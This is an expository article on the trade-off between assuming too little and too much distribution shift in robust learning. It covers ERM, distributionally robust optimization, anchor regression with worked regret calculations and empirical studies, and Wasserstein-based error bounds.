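# Assuming too little or too much distribution shift: the trade-off in robust learning

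## What a learner assumes about the target domain

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a machine learning model is trained on and the data it is used on. The source domain is the probability distribution that produced the training data, and the target domain is the distribution on which the trained model has to work. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a spam filter trained on a person's office email and then used on the same person's home computer. Personal email differs from business email, so the filter may well discard many personal messages. *Robust Generalization despite Distribution Shift via Minimum Discriminating Information* (Sutter, Krause and Kuhn) describes a model for diagnosing heart disease that is trained mostly on middle-aged and older men, who may have a higher risk than the general population.

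Robust learning methods prepare a model in advance for differences between the source and target domains. The shift size is the distance between the two domains under a stated measure. The assumed shift size is the largest shift prepared for by the learner, meaning the training procedure and the people who set its options. If the assumed size is too small, the model relies on source patterns that fail in the target, but if it is too large, the model loses accuracy by guarding against changes that never come.

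### Two kinds of shift, and training that ignores both

Let X stand for the inputs, such as a patient's age and blood pressure, and Y for the outcome, such as whether the patient has the disease. Any distribution over both splits into two factors:

$$P(X,Y) = P(X)\,P(Y \mid X).$$

Covariate shift is a change in the inputs while the link from inputs to outcome stays fixed. With S for source and T for target,

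$$P_S(X) \neq P_T(X), \qquad P_S(Y \mid X) = P_T(Y \mid X).$$

Conditional shift, or Y|X shift, is a change in the relationship between inputs and labels, so that $P_S(Y \mid X) \neq P_T(Y \mid X)$. A hospital has covariate shift if its patients are younger than the training patients but the same readings mean the same risk. It has conditional shift if the same readings mean a different risk, and both shifts can happen at once. According to *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024), covariate shift is prevalent in computer vision, because people label images consistently, and conditional shift in tabular data, because tables leave out variables that matter. Conditional shift is harder for a learner because the source data may carry little information about the target.

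The standard way to train a model makes no allowance for either. Empirical risk minimization (ERM) picks the model with the lowest average loss on the training data. For training examples $z_1,\dots,z_n$, a model with parameters θ and a loss function ℓ, it solves

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta, z_i).$$

In effect, ERM assumes a shift size of zero. Redko and colleagues give an example where this assumption leads to the worst possible target error. Inputs lie between 0 and 1, and each allowed model predicts 1 below some cut-off and 0 from there up. Source inputs are spread evenly over the whole interval. The correct label is 1 everywhere except in a narrow band, say from 0.97 to 0.99, where it is 0. No cut-off classifies every input correctly. A cut-off at 0.97 misclassifies only the inputs above 0.99, which are 1% of the source, while a cut-off at 1 misclassifies the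 band, which is 2%. ERM therefore selects 0.97. If the target consists only of inputs above 0.99, this model misclassifies all of them, even though a cut-off at 1 would classify them all correctly.

Target regret measures this kind of damage. It is a model's expected loss on the target minus the lowest expected loss that any allowed model could reach there:

$$\text{regret}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{P_T}[\ell(\theta,Z)] - \min_{\theta'} \mathbb{E}_{P_T}[\ell(\theta',Z)].$$

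In the cut-off example the regret is 1 − 0 = 1, the maximum. The subtraction matters because some targets are hard, and the learner's assumption does not cause the high loss on them.

### Why some assumption is unavoidable

Learning under an arbitrary and unknown shift "in general is hopeless", as Sutter and colleagues put it. Suppose the source has no data in some region A of the input space, and nothing restricts the labels there. Then, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) argues, two target problems can agree on every source observation and disagree on A, so no learner that sees only source data can guarantee a low error on both. If the target lies wholly inside A and the two problems have opposite labels, any classifier's two error rates add up to 1. At least one of them is therefore a half or more, so no classifier can guarantee a lower error than random guessing on both problems.

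Even when the link from X to Y stays fixed, as covariate shift assumes, a learner without labelled target examples can still fail unless the inputs of the two domains are also similar and some single model does well on both. Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010) proved this in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*. In an example that Redko and colleagues take from this line of work, the source inputs sit at the odd multiples of a tiny step, all with label 0, and the target inputs sit at the even multiples, all with label 1. One labelling rule covers both domains, so the covariate shift condition holds. The points interleave so finely that cut-off models can hardly separate the two sets of inputs. Yet the best cut-off for the source gets nearly the whole target wrong.

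More source data and careful validation may not help either. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) considers two processes that could both have generated the training data, and bounds how often any selection rule can pick the right one. The bound applies to cross-validation, which tests models on held-out portions of the training set. It is restrictive when the sample size is far below σ²/ε², where σ² is the noise variance and ε is the gap between the processes within the range of the training data. With σ = 1 and ε = 0.01, that means well under 10,000 samples. If the processes are identical in that range, no amount of training data can distinguish them.

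A learner can know every label and still not know which model to choose for the target. Redko and colleagues describe a source with three equally likely points, which for simplicity can lie on a line. The origin has label 0, and the points on either side of it have label 1. The learner must choose a single cut that assigns 1 to everything on one side and 0 to everything on the other, and no cut classifies all three points correctly. A target made up in equal parts of the origin and one outer point does have a perfect cut, but which cut is perfect depends on the outer point. A learner that sees only the source will therefore have an error of at least one half on one of these two targets, whichever cut it chooses. The problem would disappear if the learner could use any rule, or if it had a few unlabelled target points.

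A guarantee about the target domain needs assumptions that relate the region of the training data to the region of the evaluation. *Hierarchical Domain Generalization* (2026) calls these structural assumptions. A limit on the size of the shift is one of them, and probably the crudest.

### Ambiguity sets and the worst case

The usual way to turn a limit into a training method is to define the set of targets the learner considers possible. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024) call this the ambiguity set in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*. It is most often a ball containing all distributions Q within a radius r of a centre, typically the empirical distribution $\hat P_n$ of the training data.

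$$\mathcal{B}_r = \{\,Q : D(Q, \hat P_n) \le r\,\}$$

D may be, for example, a Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability must move to turn one distribution into the other, or a divergence, which compares the weights that two distributions give to the same outcomes. D should compare labels as well as inputs, because in the odd-and-even example the inputs barely differ and all the harm comes from the labels.

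Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) then chooses the model whose worst expected loss over the ambiguity set is lowest:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{Q \in \mathcal{B}_r}\ \mathbb{E}_{Q}[\ell(\theta, Z)].$$

At r = 0 the ball contains only the training distribution, and DRO becomes ERM. For larger r, *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) interprets the radius as the largest departure from the source that the method treats as plausible. A small radius may leave the target outside the ball, while a large one covers more possible targets but makes the method more conservative.

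The worst-case rule is much older than machine learning. The statistician Abraham Wald proposed choosing the decision whose worst outcome is least bad, a rule known as maximin for payoffs and minimax for losses. In *Statistical Decision Functions*, Wald (1949) drew on the theory of two-person zero-sum games and proved that minimax solutions exist under rather weak conditions. A biography of Wald on a University of St Andrews website notes some disagreement over how much of this idea came from John von Neumann's 1928 paper.

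Kuhn and colleagues trace the later steps. In 1958 Herbert Scarf studied a seller who must order stock knowing only the mean and variance of demand, which was in substance a DRO problem. In 1973 Soyster proposed robust optimization, which replaces probabilities with a set of possible parameter values and optimizes for the worst of them. Researchers neglected the idea until the late 1990s. Robust optimization can be too conservative in practice because it treats every value in the set alike, and this complaint drew people to DRO, which keeps probabilities but lets them vary. Early ambiguity sets fixed only moments such as the mean and variance, so they always included some implausible distributions, however much data there was. In the 2010s researchers began using balls with an adjustable radius, and so had to decide how large the radius should be.

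### Two groups and two models

A small example has the whole trade-off in it. Group 1 makes up 90% of the source and group 2 makes up 10%. Model A has a loss of 0.1 on group 1 and 0.9 on group 2. Model B has a loss of 0.3 on both. The only thing that can change in the target is q, the share of group 2, so

$$L_A(q) = 0.1(1-q) + 0.9q = 0.1 + 0.8q, \qquad L_B(q) = 0.3.$$

The two losses are equal at q = 0.25, and B is better for larger q. On the source, A has a loss of 0.18 and B has a loss of 0.30, so ERM picks A.

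The shift size is how far q moves from 0.1. A learner with a radius of 0.1 prepares for any q up to 0.2, and one with a radius of 0.3 prepares for any q up to 0.4. The worst case for A is always the largest q the learner prepares for.

| Assumption | Worst loss of A | Worst loss of B | Choice | Loss if q = 0.1 | Loss if q = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| q is at most 0.2 | 0.26 | 0.30 | A | 0.18 (regret 0) | 0.50 (regret 0.20) |
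| q is at most 0.4 | 0.42 | 0.30 | B | 0.30 (regret 0.12) | 0.30 (regret 0) |

A learner makes an over-aggressive assumption when it assumes a smaller shift than the true one, and so relies too heavily on source patterns. It makes an over-conservative assumption when it assumes a larger shift than the true one, and so loses accuracy by protecting against changes that do not occur.

These definitions compare the assumed shift with the true shift, and a wrong assumption does not always hurt performance. If q turns out to be 0.5, the true shift is 0.4 and both learners in the table were over-aggressive, but only the one that chose A performs worse as a result. If q stays at 0.1, both were over-conservative, but only the one that chose B performs worse. With two models to choose from, an error matters only if it puts the learner on the wrong side of 0.25. Where models vary continuously, a change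 in the radius usually shifts the choice a little, and performance worsens gradually as the error grows.

The worst-case rule also attaches no probabilities to values of q. Someone who assigned probability p to q = 0.5 and 1 − p to q = 0.1 would prefer B only if p exceeded 0.375. DRO can't use such probabilities, because it only specifies which values of q are in the set. Kuhn and colleagues defend DRO by citing ambiguity aversion. Many people would rather bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 blue balls than on one with an unknown mix, even when the unknown urn might offer better odds. This may explain why a worst-case rule appeals to people, but it doesn't help them choose a radius.

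Both kinds of loss also appear in trained systems. *Interactive Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Learning with General Function Approximation* (2026) reports results for agents in a coordination game, where the shift is a change in the game's transition probabilities. With no shift, the average return was 0.366 for a training radius of zero and about 0.33 to 0.35 for positive radii. Under a shift of 0.4, it was 0.037 for a radius of zero, 0.214 for 0.1 and 0.254 for 0.2, with diminishing gains from larger radii. A positive radius therefore lowered the return without a shift by at most about a tenth, while agents trained with a radius of zero lost about nine tenths of their return under the shift. Even a radius far below the true shift prevented much of that loss. These results come from one game with three random seeds, and in other settings a positive radius could easily lose more return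 without a shift than it saves under one.

### Two purposes of a radius

*Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* (Blanchet, Li and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two reasons for setting a radius above zero. One is sampling error. A finite training set represents the source imperfectly, and a model can overfit to chance patterns in it. The other is a real difference between source and target.

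In the two-group example, suppose the learner estimates the share of group 2 from a sample of n people. The standard deviation of the estimate is $\sqrt{0.1 \times 0.9 / n}$, which is 0.03 for 100 people and 0.003 for 10,000, so a radius of two standard deviations falls from 0.06 to 0.006. But if the target share is 0.5, the radius must be about 0.4 to cover it, regardless of the sample size.

Much of the theory of DRO concerns sampling error. Kuhn and colleagues explain that if the radius decays to zero as the data grow, DRO eventually reduces to ordinary expected-loss minimization under the source. Li and colleagues observe that most existing guarantees require this decay, which makes DRO a remedy for overfitting but not for shifts of any real size. The decay can be slow. In one guarantee they cite, for data with d > 2 dimensions, the radius shrinks like $n^{-1/d}$, so halving it in ten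 dimensions takes 1,024 times as much data. But with enough data, a learner that takes its radius from such a formula will still be over-aggressive about any real shift. Tuning the radius on held-out source data has the same flaw. In the two-group example, a large held-out sample favours A however far the target has moved.

Sutter and colleagues handle distribution shift and sampling error separately. In their heart-disease example, the average age in the general population is known to lie between 40 and 45, and the learner uses this fact to adjust the training distribution before placing a ball of possible distributions around it. The ball's radius then only has to account for sampling error, so it can safely shrink as data from more patients are added.

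## A regression problem in which both errors can be calculated

The extra loss caused by a wrong assumption about distribution shift seldom has a formula. Linear regression is an exception if the shift moves the variables by fixed amounts. *Anchor regression* (Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues, 2019) proposed a method for this case with one parameter, γ (gamma), which sets how strong a shift the learner prepares for. In one of the paper's small examples, a few lines of algebra give the target loss for every γ and every true shift.

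### The anchor variable and the penalty

Anchor regression needs source data that already vary because of a known external factor. An anchor variable, A, records that factor, such as the hospital that treated a patient, the day of a measurement or the batch of an experiment. A may influence the inputs X, the outcome Y and any hidden variables H, but none of them may influence A. The learner has to observe A in the source data but not in the target data.

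A linear model with coefficients b predicts $X^{\top}b$, and its residual is $Y - X^{\top}b$. Let $P_A$ stand for the best linear prediction from the anchor alone. If the anchor is the hospital, $P_A$ of the residual is the mean residual in each hospital, and the remainder is the variation among patients within a hospital. With all variables centred at zero, anchor regression chooses

$$b^{\gamma} = \arg\min_b\ \mathbb{E}\big[((\mathrm{Id}-P_A)(Y-X^{\top}b))^2\big] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[(P_A(Y-X^{\top}b))^2\big],$$

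where Id leaves its argument unchanged. A large γ penalizes models that predict too high in some hospitals and too low in others. The computation is easy. The learner multiplies the hospital means of X and Y by √γ, leaves each patient's deviation from those means alone, and runs ordinary least squares on the result. With γ = 4, for example, the differences between hospitals double before the fit.

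Three older methods are special cases:

- **γ = 0 is partialling out.** The learner removes everything that the anchor explains from both X and Y, and regresses what is left of Y on what is left of X.
- **γ = 1 is ordinary least squares.** The two terms add up to the usual squared error, so this is ERM for a linear model.
- **γ → ∞ is instrumental variables regression**, in the form known as two-stage least squares. Only the variation that the anchor explains counts.

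An instrument is a variable that affects Y only through X. If the anchor is an instrument, the infinite limit recovers the causal coefficient, which is the change in Y when an outside force raises X by one unit. Anchor regression also allows anchors that affect Y or H directly, though the limit is then no longer the causal coefficient. *Deconfounding and Causal Regularization for Stability and External Validity* (Bühlmann and Ćevid, 2020) points out that economists had already used an equivalent family, the k-class estimators, mainly to reduce the variance of two-stage least squares. Anchor regression newly connected these estimators to distribution shift.

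### Why γ is the strength of the shift

Suppose that each of X, Y and H is a linear function of the others, plus noise, plus a contribution from the anchor. Collect the anchor's contributions in a vector MA, where the matrix M records which variables the anchor moves and how far. In the target, some other vector v takes the place of MA, and everything else stays the same. Theorem 1 of Rothenhäusler and colleagues is that, for every b,

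$$\mathbb{E}\big[((\mathrm{Id}-P_A)(Y-X^{\top}b))^2\big] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[(P_A(Y-X^{\top}b))^2\big] = \sup_{v\in C^{\gamma}} \mathbb{E}_v\big[(Y-X^{\top}b)^2\big],$$

$$C^{\gamma} = \{\,v : vv^{\top} \preceq \gamma\, M\,\mathbb{E}[AA^{\top}]\,M^{\top}\,\}.$$

The symbol ⪯ means that the right side minus the left is positive semidefinite. So v may move the variables only in directions in which the anchor moved them in the source, and in each of those directions its square may be at most γ times the average square in the source.

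The proof uses the fact that, in a linear system, the residual is the sum of a noise term, which the shift does not affect, and a term $w^{\top}v$ that is linear in the shift, where $w$ depends on $b$. The largest value of $(w^{\top}v)^2$ over $C^{\gamma}$ is γ times the mean square of this second term in the source, which is the quantity that γ multiplies.

Anchor regression is therefore a form of DRO with $C^{\gamma}$ as the ambiguity set. The assumed shift size is √γ, in units of the variation in the source. Bühlmann and Ćevid write that γ = 5 corresponds to perturbations √5 (about 2.24) times as large as the observed ones.

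On this scale ERM has an assumed shift size of 1, not 0, because 0 means no push from the anchor at all. The source data already contain such pushes, so least squares protects against shifts about as large as those in the data it was fitted on. Partialling out, at 0, makes no allowance for shift.

### The example

Rothenhäusler and colleagues use an anchor that is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and three independent noise terms with mean 0 and variance 1. The source and target equations are

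$$\begin{aligned}
\text{source:}\quad & H = \varepsilon_H, & X &= A + H + \varepsilon_X, & Y &= X + 2H + \varepsilon_Y,\\
\text{target:}\quad & H = \varepsilon_H, & X &= t + H + \varepsilon_X, & Y &= X + 2H + \varepsilon_Y.
\end{aligned}$$

The causal coefficient of X is 1. But the hidden variable H raises both X and Y, so a high X is also a sign of a high H, and the best coefficient for predicting Y from X within either anchor group is 2. In the target, an outside force has moved X by t, and this part of X carries no information about H. It raises Y by only t, but it raises the prediction of a model with a coefficient of 2 by 2t, so the model predicts too high by t on average.

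Changing only the equation for X produces a conditional shift as well as a covariate shift. In the target, the mean of Y given X is 2X − t, which depends on t. A hidden common cause is enough to make a shift in the inputs also change the relationship between inputs and outcome.

In the source, the residual is

$$Y - bX = (1-b)A + (1-b)\varepsilon_X + (3-b)H + \varepsilon_Y.$$

The anchor explains only the first term, so the objective is $(1-b)^2(\gamma+1) + (3-b)^2 + 1$. Setting its derivative to zero gives

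$$b^{\gamma} = \frac{\gamma+4}{\gamma+2}.$$

In the target, t replaces A, and the loss is

$$L_t(b) = (1-b)^2(t^2+1) + (3-b)^2 + 1.$$

This is the training objective with t² in place of γ. The ambiguity set consists of all t with t² ≤ γ, and the worst case occurs when t² = γ.

| Method | γ | b | Loss at t = 0 | Loss at t = 1.8 | Loss at t = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partialling out | 0 | 2 | 3.00 | 6.24 | 28.00 |
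| Least squares | 1 | 1.67 | 3.22 | 4.66 | 14.33 |
| Anchor regression | 5 | 1.29 | 4.02 | 4.28 | 6.06 |
| Instrumental variables | ∞ | 1 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| Best γ for each t | t² | varies | 3.00 | 4.24 | 4.85 |

Rothenhäusler and colleagues chose t = 1.8 to show that sometimes none of the three older methods is the best. The ideal γ for this t is 3.24, but any γ between 1 and about 18.7 beats all three.

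The causal coefficient has a loss of 5 whatever t is. A worst-case learner chooses it when it puts no limit on how far X may shift. Causal models withstand arbitrarily strong disturbances of the inputs, a point that Kook, Sick and Bühlmann (2021), in *Distributional Anchor Regression*, trace to work by Trygve Haavelmo in 1943. But the causal model is less accurate under small shifts, and with no shift its loss is two thirds higher than that of partialling out.

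### The cost of a wrong γ

The following formula for the target regret is a calculation made here from the equations of the example, and not a result quoted from the paper. The loss $L_t(b)$ is a parabola in b that has its minimum at $b^{t^2}$ and rises from there by $(t^2+2)$ times the squared distance. Hence

$$\text{regret}(\gamma,t) = (t^2+2)\,\big(b^{\gamma}-b^{t^2}\big)^2 = \frac{4(\gamma-t^2)^2}{(\gamma+2)^2(t^2+2)}.$$

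The assumption is over-aggressive when γ is below t² and over-conservative when γ is above it. At the two ends of the scale the formula becomes

$$\text{regret}(0,t) = \frac{t^4}{t^2+2}, \qquad \text{regret}(\infty,t) = \frac{4}{t^2+2}.$$

With γ = 0, the regret grows without limit as t grows. With infinite γ, it never exceeds 2, and it reaches 2 only when there is no shift. At t = 5, the regret is 23.1 with γ = 0 and 0.15 with infinite γ. Moderate errors of equal size also produce different regrets. If t² is 5, the regret is 3.57 with γ = 0 and 0.10 with γ = 10.

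A moderate γ performs well even under shifts well beyond the range it was chosen for, so an infinite γ is not always the better choice. A finite γ beats the causal coefficient whenever t² is less than 2γ + 2. With γ = 5, the guarantee covers shifts up to 2.24, but the model remains better than the causal one up to 3.46. Past that point, its regret also grows without limit, roughly as 4t²/49.

The asymmetry arises partly because the shift has no upper bound and the loss is squared, so the error of any coefficient other than 1 grows without limit as the shift grows. If |t| could never exceed 1, the ranking would reverse: the excess error would be at most 1/3 for γ = 0 and at least 4/3 for infinite γ. The asymmetry also depends on one of the allowed models cancelling the shift completely, which may not be possible in other problems.

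The ceiling of 2 depends on how much the hidden variable contributes. If Y is X + cH plus noise, every regret in the formula is multiplied by c²/4, and the ceiling becomes c²/2, which is 200 for c = 20. The regret is still bounded, but the bound is too large to offer much reassurance to a learner who faces no shift.

The formula assumes that the source distribution is known exactly. With finite data, two-stage least squares can have a very large or even infinite variance, as Bühlmann and Ćevid note, and then the error from assuming too much shift is unbounded too. Sampling error also limits how large a shift the learner can prepare for. Londschien (2026), in *CVaR anchor regression protects against rare shifts*, shows that when every environment (each value of the anchor, such as one hospital) supplies n observations, noise in the estimated means keeps the effective γ from rising above n.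 With 100 patients per hospital, a learner who sets γ to infinity is protected only against shifts up to about ten times as large as those in the source.

The same formula can be used when only an upper bound on the shift is known, say |t| ≤ 5. The worst-case rule then gives γ = 25, and the regret is 1.71 if no shift occurs. Minimizing the largest possible regret over the same range instead gives γ ≈ 5.35, and the regret never exceeds 1.06. So even a correct bound can lead to high regret if γ is chosen only to minimize the loss under the largest shift. Another option is to move the set towards the target instead of enlarging it, as targeted anchor regression does.

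### When the shift comes from another direction

So far the shift has acted on X, as the causal model assumes. Rothenhäusler and colleagues also consider a shift in the hidden variable H. They suppose that someone already knows the causal coefficient, perhaps from earlier experiments. Predicting with that coefficient does worse at every shift strength than partialling out, least squares and anchor regression with γ = 5.

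A version with the same coefficients as before makes the reason visible. Let the anchor act on H instead of X, so that the source has

$$H = A + \varepsilon_H, \qquad X = H + \varepsilon_X, \qquad Y = X + 2H + \varepsilon_Y,$$

and let t replace A in the target. The target loss becomes

$$(3-b)^2(t^2+1) + (1-b)^2 + 1.$$

This is the earlier loss with (1 − b) and (3 − b) exchanged. The coefficient that cancels the shift is now 3, and anchor regression moves from 2 towards 3 as γ rises, away from the causal value of 1. Its losses are the same as those in the table above. The causal coefficient has a loss of 4t² + 5, which is 5 at t = 0, about 18 at t = 1.8 and 105 at t = 5. Someone who relies on it has prepared for unlimited shifts in X, which do not occur here, and for no shifts in H.

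Anchor regression works here only because the anchor moved H in the source as well. Suppose instead that the source is the original example, in which the anchor moves X, and that the target shifts H by 5. The loss is then 28 for partialling out, 77.5 for anchor regression with γ = 5, and 105 for the causal limit. Every increase in γ raises the loss. A learner that responds to poor results in this target by assuming a larger shift will therefore do worse, because the ambiguity set grows only in the directions of shift already present in the source.

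More varied source data can widen the set of directions in which a method protects. *Anchor regression* uses differences in means between environments. Distributional robustness via invariant gradients (DRIG), the method in *Causality-oriented robustness* (2023), also uses differences in variances. If the variances shift at all, DRIG protects in strictly more directions than anchor regression, and often in many more.

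Berarducci, Lembo and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction*, dispense with the causal model altogether. They take two source environments and compute the second moments of X and Y in each, meaning the averages of all squares and products. Their ambiguity set contains every distribution whose second-moment matrix stays below

$$\tfrac12 M_+ + \tfrac{\gamma}{2} M_\Delta^+,$$

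where $M_+$ is the sum of the two source matrices and $M_\Delta^+$ is a positive semidefinite version of their difference. The worst loss over this set again equals a penalized training loss. Neither environment has to be free of disturbance, and the true relationship between X and Y need not be linear. On their scale γ = 0 is least squares on the pooled data, so values of γ from the two methods are not comparable.

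One of their examples also shows how robust prediction differs from causal estimation. The second environment shifts two inputs and the outcome, Y. The first input causes Y and the second is an effect of Y, so the causal coefficients are 1 and 0. As γ grows, the robust coefficients approach 0.44 and −0.92. The method gives the second input a large coefficient, even though it has no causal influence on Y, because shifts in Y also change that input, which makes it useful for prediction. Bühlmann and Ćevid call the infinite limit of anchor regression the "diluted causal" parameter for a related reason. It keeps the stability of a causal model under the shifts in question, but usually not the causal meaning.

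### Results on real data

Outside constructed examples, nobody knows the true t, and the linear model holds only roughly. The applications therefore test whether a γ above 1 helps under shift and how much it increases error without shift.

Rothenhäusler and colleagues predicted hourly bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., from temperature, perceived temperature, humidity and wind speed. The data contain 17,379 hours from 2011 and 2012, and the anchor is the day. They trained on four fifths of the period, tested on the remaining block, and measured how the average squared error varied from day to day. As γ rose, the errors on the worst days fell, while those on the best days rose slightly. The 90% quantile of the daily error was lowest at a γ of about 2, where it was 10% lower than with least squares. The 5% quantile was lowest at a γ of about 0.35.

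If X, Y and A are jointly Gaussian, the best γ for each quantile is, in theory, the same quantile of a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, which is 2.7 for the 90% quantile and 0.004 for the 5% quantile. The 90% value is near the measured one, but the 5% value is far off. Rothenhäusler and colleagues advise against choosing γ this way and prefer to test on environments left out of the training data.

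Their other data set, used more to study replication than prediction, records the activity of 12,948 genes in 13 human tissues. For each of 200 randomly chosen genes, they ranked the other genes by how strongly they were associated with it in one tissue, then counted how many of the top 20 reappeared in another tissue. Rankings based on coefficients that stayed away from zero for all γ between 0 and 1 replicated better than rankings from the lasso, a standard method for regression with many inputs. Prediction across tissues was hard, as lasso models explained 37% of the variance on average within a tissue and none in a different tissue.

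Climate simulations allow a more direct comparison of the two errors, because researchers can set the size of the shift. Székely, Sippel and colleagues (2022), in *Robust detection and attribution of climate change under interventions*, predicted the warming influence of carbon dioxide, in watts per square metre, from maps of surface temperature. The anchor was the strength of the sun, which varied by up to 6 watts per square metre in the training data and by 25 in the strongest test.

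| | Error with a normal sun | Error under strong solar shifts |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 1 | 0.33 | 1.32 |
| γ = 100 | 0.42 | 0.62 |

The larger γ raised the root mean squared error by 27% when the sun stayed normal and cut it by 53% when the sun changed. By Theorem 1, the best γ for a shift 25/6 times as large as the training variation is roughly 17, or somewhat more if part of the training data has an unperturbed sun. A γ of 100 was therefore probably too conservative even in the strongest test, though it still did much better than least squares there. This agrees with the pattern in the worked example, but comparing only two values cannot show which γ was best.

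The largest application had less dramatic results. *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (Londschien, Burger and colleagues, 2025) used data on 400,000 intensive care patients from nine databases in the United States, Europe and China. It tested linear anchor regression and a non-linear version built from decision trees, for which the theorem gives no guarantee. In predicting creatinine, a marker of kidney function, 24 hours ahead, values of γ above 1 reduced the tree model's squared error by about 1% for four target databases and by about 3% for a Chinese children's hospital, the most dissimilar target. Linear anchor regression reduced the error by between 1% and 3% on three targets.

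Londschien and colleagues argue that these percentages understate the benefit. They asked how many patients from the target hospital a model trained only on local data would need to match the anchor model. For several targets, anchor regression could roughly double that number. But this gain depends on finding a good γ, and choosing γ by leaving out one database at a time tended to give values between 1 and 4, which were too small for the most dissimilar hospitals.

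The intensive care study also provides evidence against treating γ as a measure of shift alone. In the linear models, a tenfold increase in ordinary regularization, which shrinks all coefficients towards zero, lowered the best γ about tenfold. Londschien and colleagues know of no explanation for this. Someone who set γ to match the true size of the shift could still choose a poor value, because the best γ also varied with the amount of regularization. The databases also differed in how hard prediction was, and these differences were far larger than the improvement from anchor regression, so the hospitals with the largest errors were not always those with the largest shifts.

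### Rare shifts and common ones

A single γ enlarges the ambiguity set in every direction at once, so covering rare shifts can make a learner over-conservative about common ones. Londschien's 2026 paper gives an example with two inputs. In 90% of the source data the anchor shifts the first input by 1 in either direction, and in the other 10% it shifts the second input by 3. The average squared shift is 0.9 for both inputs (0.9 × 1² and 0.1 × 3²), so anchor regression treats them alike. To cover a shift of 3 in the second input, γ must be at least 10. The set then also includes shifts of 3 in the first input, although the source data contain none larger than 1 in that input.

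Londschien's remedy is to average the squared mean residuals over only the worst fraction α of environments, rather than all of them. This average is called the conditional value at risk (CVaR). In the example, α = 0.1 covers the rare shifts with γ = 1. The proof allows the noise to differ between environments. Unlike minimizing the largest total loss, the penalty does not give an environment extra weight just because its outcomes are noisy.

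Londschien tested this on New York taxi fares, with the pickup zone as the anchor. The training data were about six million trips from July 2019, and the test data were about 200,000 trips from April 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic. For linear models, decision trees and a neural network, lowering α and γ together reduced the average error in the worst tenth of zones while the overall average stayed about the same.

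The gain depends on how the shifts are distributed. If they follow an elliptical distribution, such as a Gaussian, a smaller α has the same effect as a larger γ but makes the estimate noisier. In Londschien's simulations with non-elliptical shifts, a smaller α gave lower losses with about 1,000 observations or more, but with fewer it sometimes did worse than ordinary anchor regression.

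## How an error bound depends on the assumed radius

Most learning problems have no exact regret formula like the one for anchor regression, so theorists usually prove upper bounds on target regret. Li and colleagues did this in 2026 for ERM, DRO and a newer method called robust satisficing. In their DRO bound, one term falls as the radius grows and another rises, so the bound reflects the harm from assuming too little shift as well as from assuming too much.

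### The cost of moving probability

The bounds measure the shift size by the Wasserstein distance. Think of the source distribution as a heap of sand, and of the target as another heap with the same total weight. Moving a share m of the sand over a distance d costs m × d. The Wasserstein distance is the cost of the cheapest plan that turns one heap into the other:

$$W(P,Q) = \min_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{(Z,Z')\sim\pi}\,\|Z-Z'\|.$$

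A plan π is a joint distribution in which Z follows P and Z′ follows Q. Lee and Raginsky (2017), in *Minimax Statistical Learning with Wasserstein Distances*, interpret it as a transport policy that gives the probabilities of the destinations Z′ for each starting point Z.

A small change for everyone and a large change for a few can count as the same shift size. If every patient's blood pressure is 5 units higher in the target, the distance is 5. It is also 5 if one patient in ten has a reading 50 units higher and the rest are unchanged. The distance also depends on which changes it counts. In a classification example, Lee and Raginsky add 1 whenever the label changes.

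The bounds also need a limit on how fast the loss can change. The Lipschitz constant L is a number such that moving a data point by a distance d changes the loss of any allowed model by at most Ld. Following the cheapest transport plan and averaging over all the mass gives

$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}_P[\ell(\theta,Z)] - \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\theta,Z)]\,\big| \le L\,W(P,Q).$$

Some losses have no such constant. Lee and Raginsky give an example in which the source data are spread evenly between 0 and 1. One model has a loss of 1 everywhere. The other has a loss of 0 below 1 and a large loss, say 10, at 1 and above. ERM picks the second model. Moving the top tenth of the data up to 1 shifts the distribution by a distance of only 0.005, but it raises that model's expected loss from 0 to 1. If the source distribution is known exactly, DRO with any radius above 0.005 picks the first model instead. The loss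 jumps at 1, so L is infinite and the bounds of Li and colleagues do not apply, although DRO clearly helps here. The squared loss used in anchor regression has a finite L only if the data are bounded, and even then L may be large.

### The bound for ERM

Write Δ for the true shift size $W(P_S,P_T)$, and $J_S$ and $J_T$ for the lowest expected losses that any allowed model reaches on the source and on the target. Suppose that the data lie in a bounded space and that the loss stays between 0 and M. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of n training examples, the ERM model satisfies

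$$\text{regret} \le \underbrace{L\Delta}_{\text{shift}} + \underbrace{(J_S-J_T)}_{\text{gap between optima}} + \underbrace{\frac{24\,\mathcal{C}}{\sqrt n} + 2M\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n}}}_{\text{sampling error}}.$$

In the proof, the source loss of the ERM model exceeds $J_S$ by at most the sampling error. Moving from source to target adds at most LΔ to the loss. Subtracting $J_T$ from the target loss then gives the regret.

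The constant 𝒞 measures how rich the set of allowed models is, and the sampling error halves when n quadruples. The gap between optima is negative if the target is harder than the source. This gap appears in all three bounds because each one bounds the target loss and then subtracts $J_T$. It does not depend on the method, so it can be ignored when comparing methods.

### Why earlier bounds could not show the trade-off

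Blanchet and colleagues describe two kinds of performance guarantee for DRO. The first bounds the excess loss on the source, where there is no shift for a larger radius to cover. The second fixes the radius and compares the trained model's worst-case loss with the lowest achievable over the same ball. Because that lowest loss changes with the radius, the guarantee does not show whether a smaller ball would have given a lower loss on the target.

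Lee and Raginsky proved a bound on target regret. They estimate the distance between the domains from unlabelled inputs, add a margin for sampling error, and use the result as the radius r. For the distance defined above, the bound is 2Lr plus sampling error that does not depend on r. The factor 2 arises because two distributions in the same ball can be 2r apart. The proof assumes that the ball contains the target, so it covers only radii of at least Δ. Within that range, the bound increases with r.

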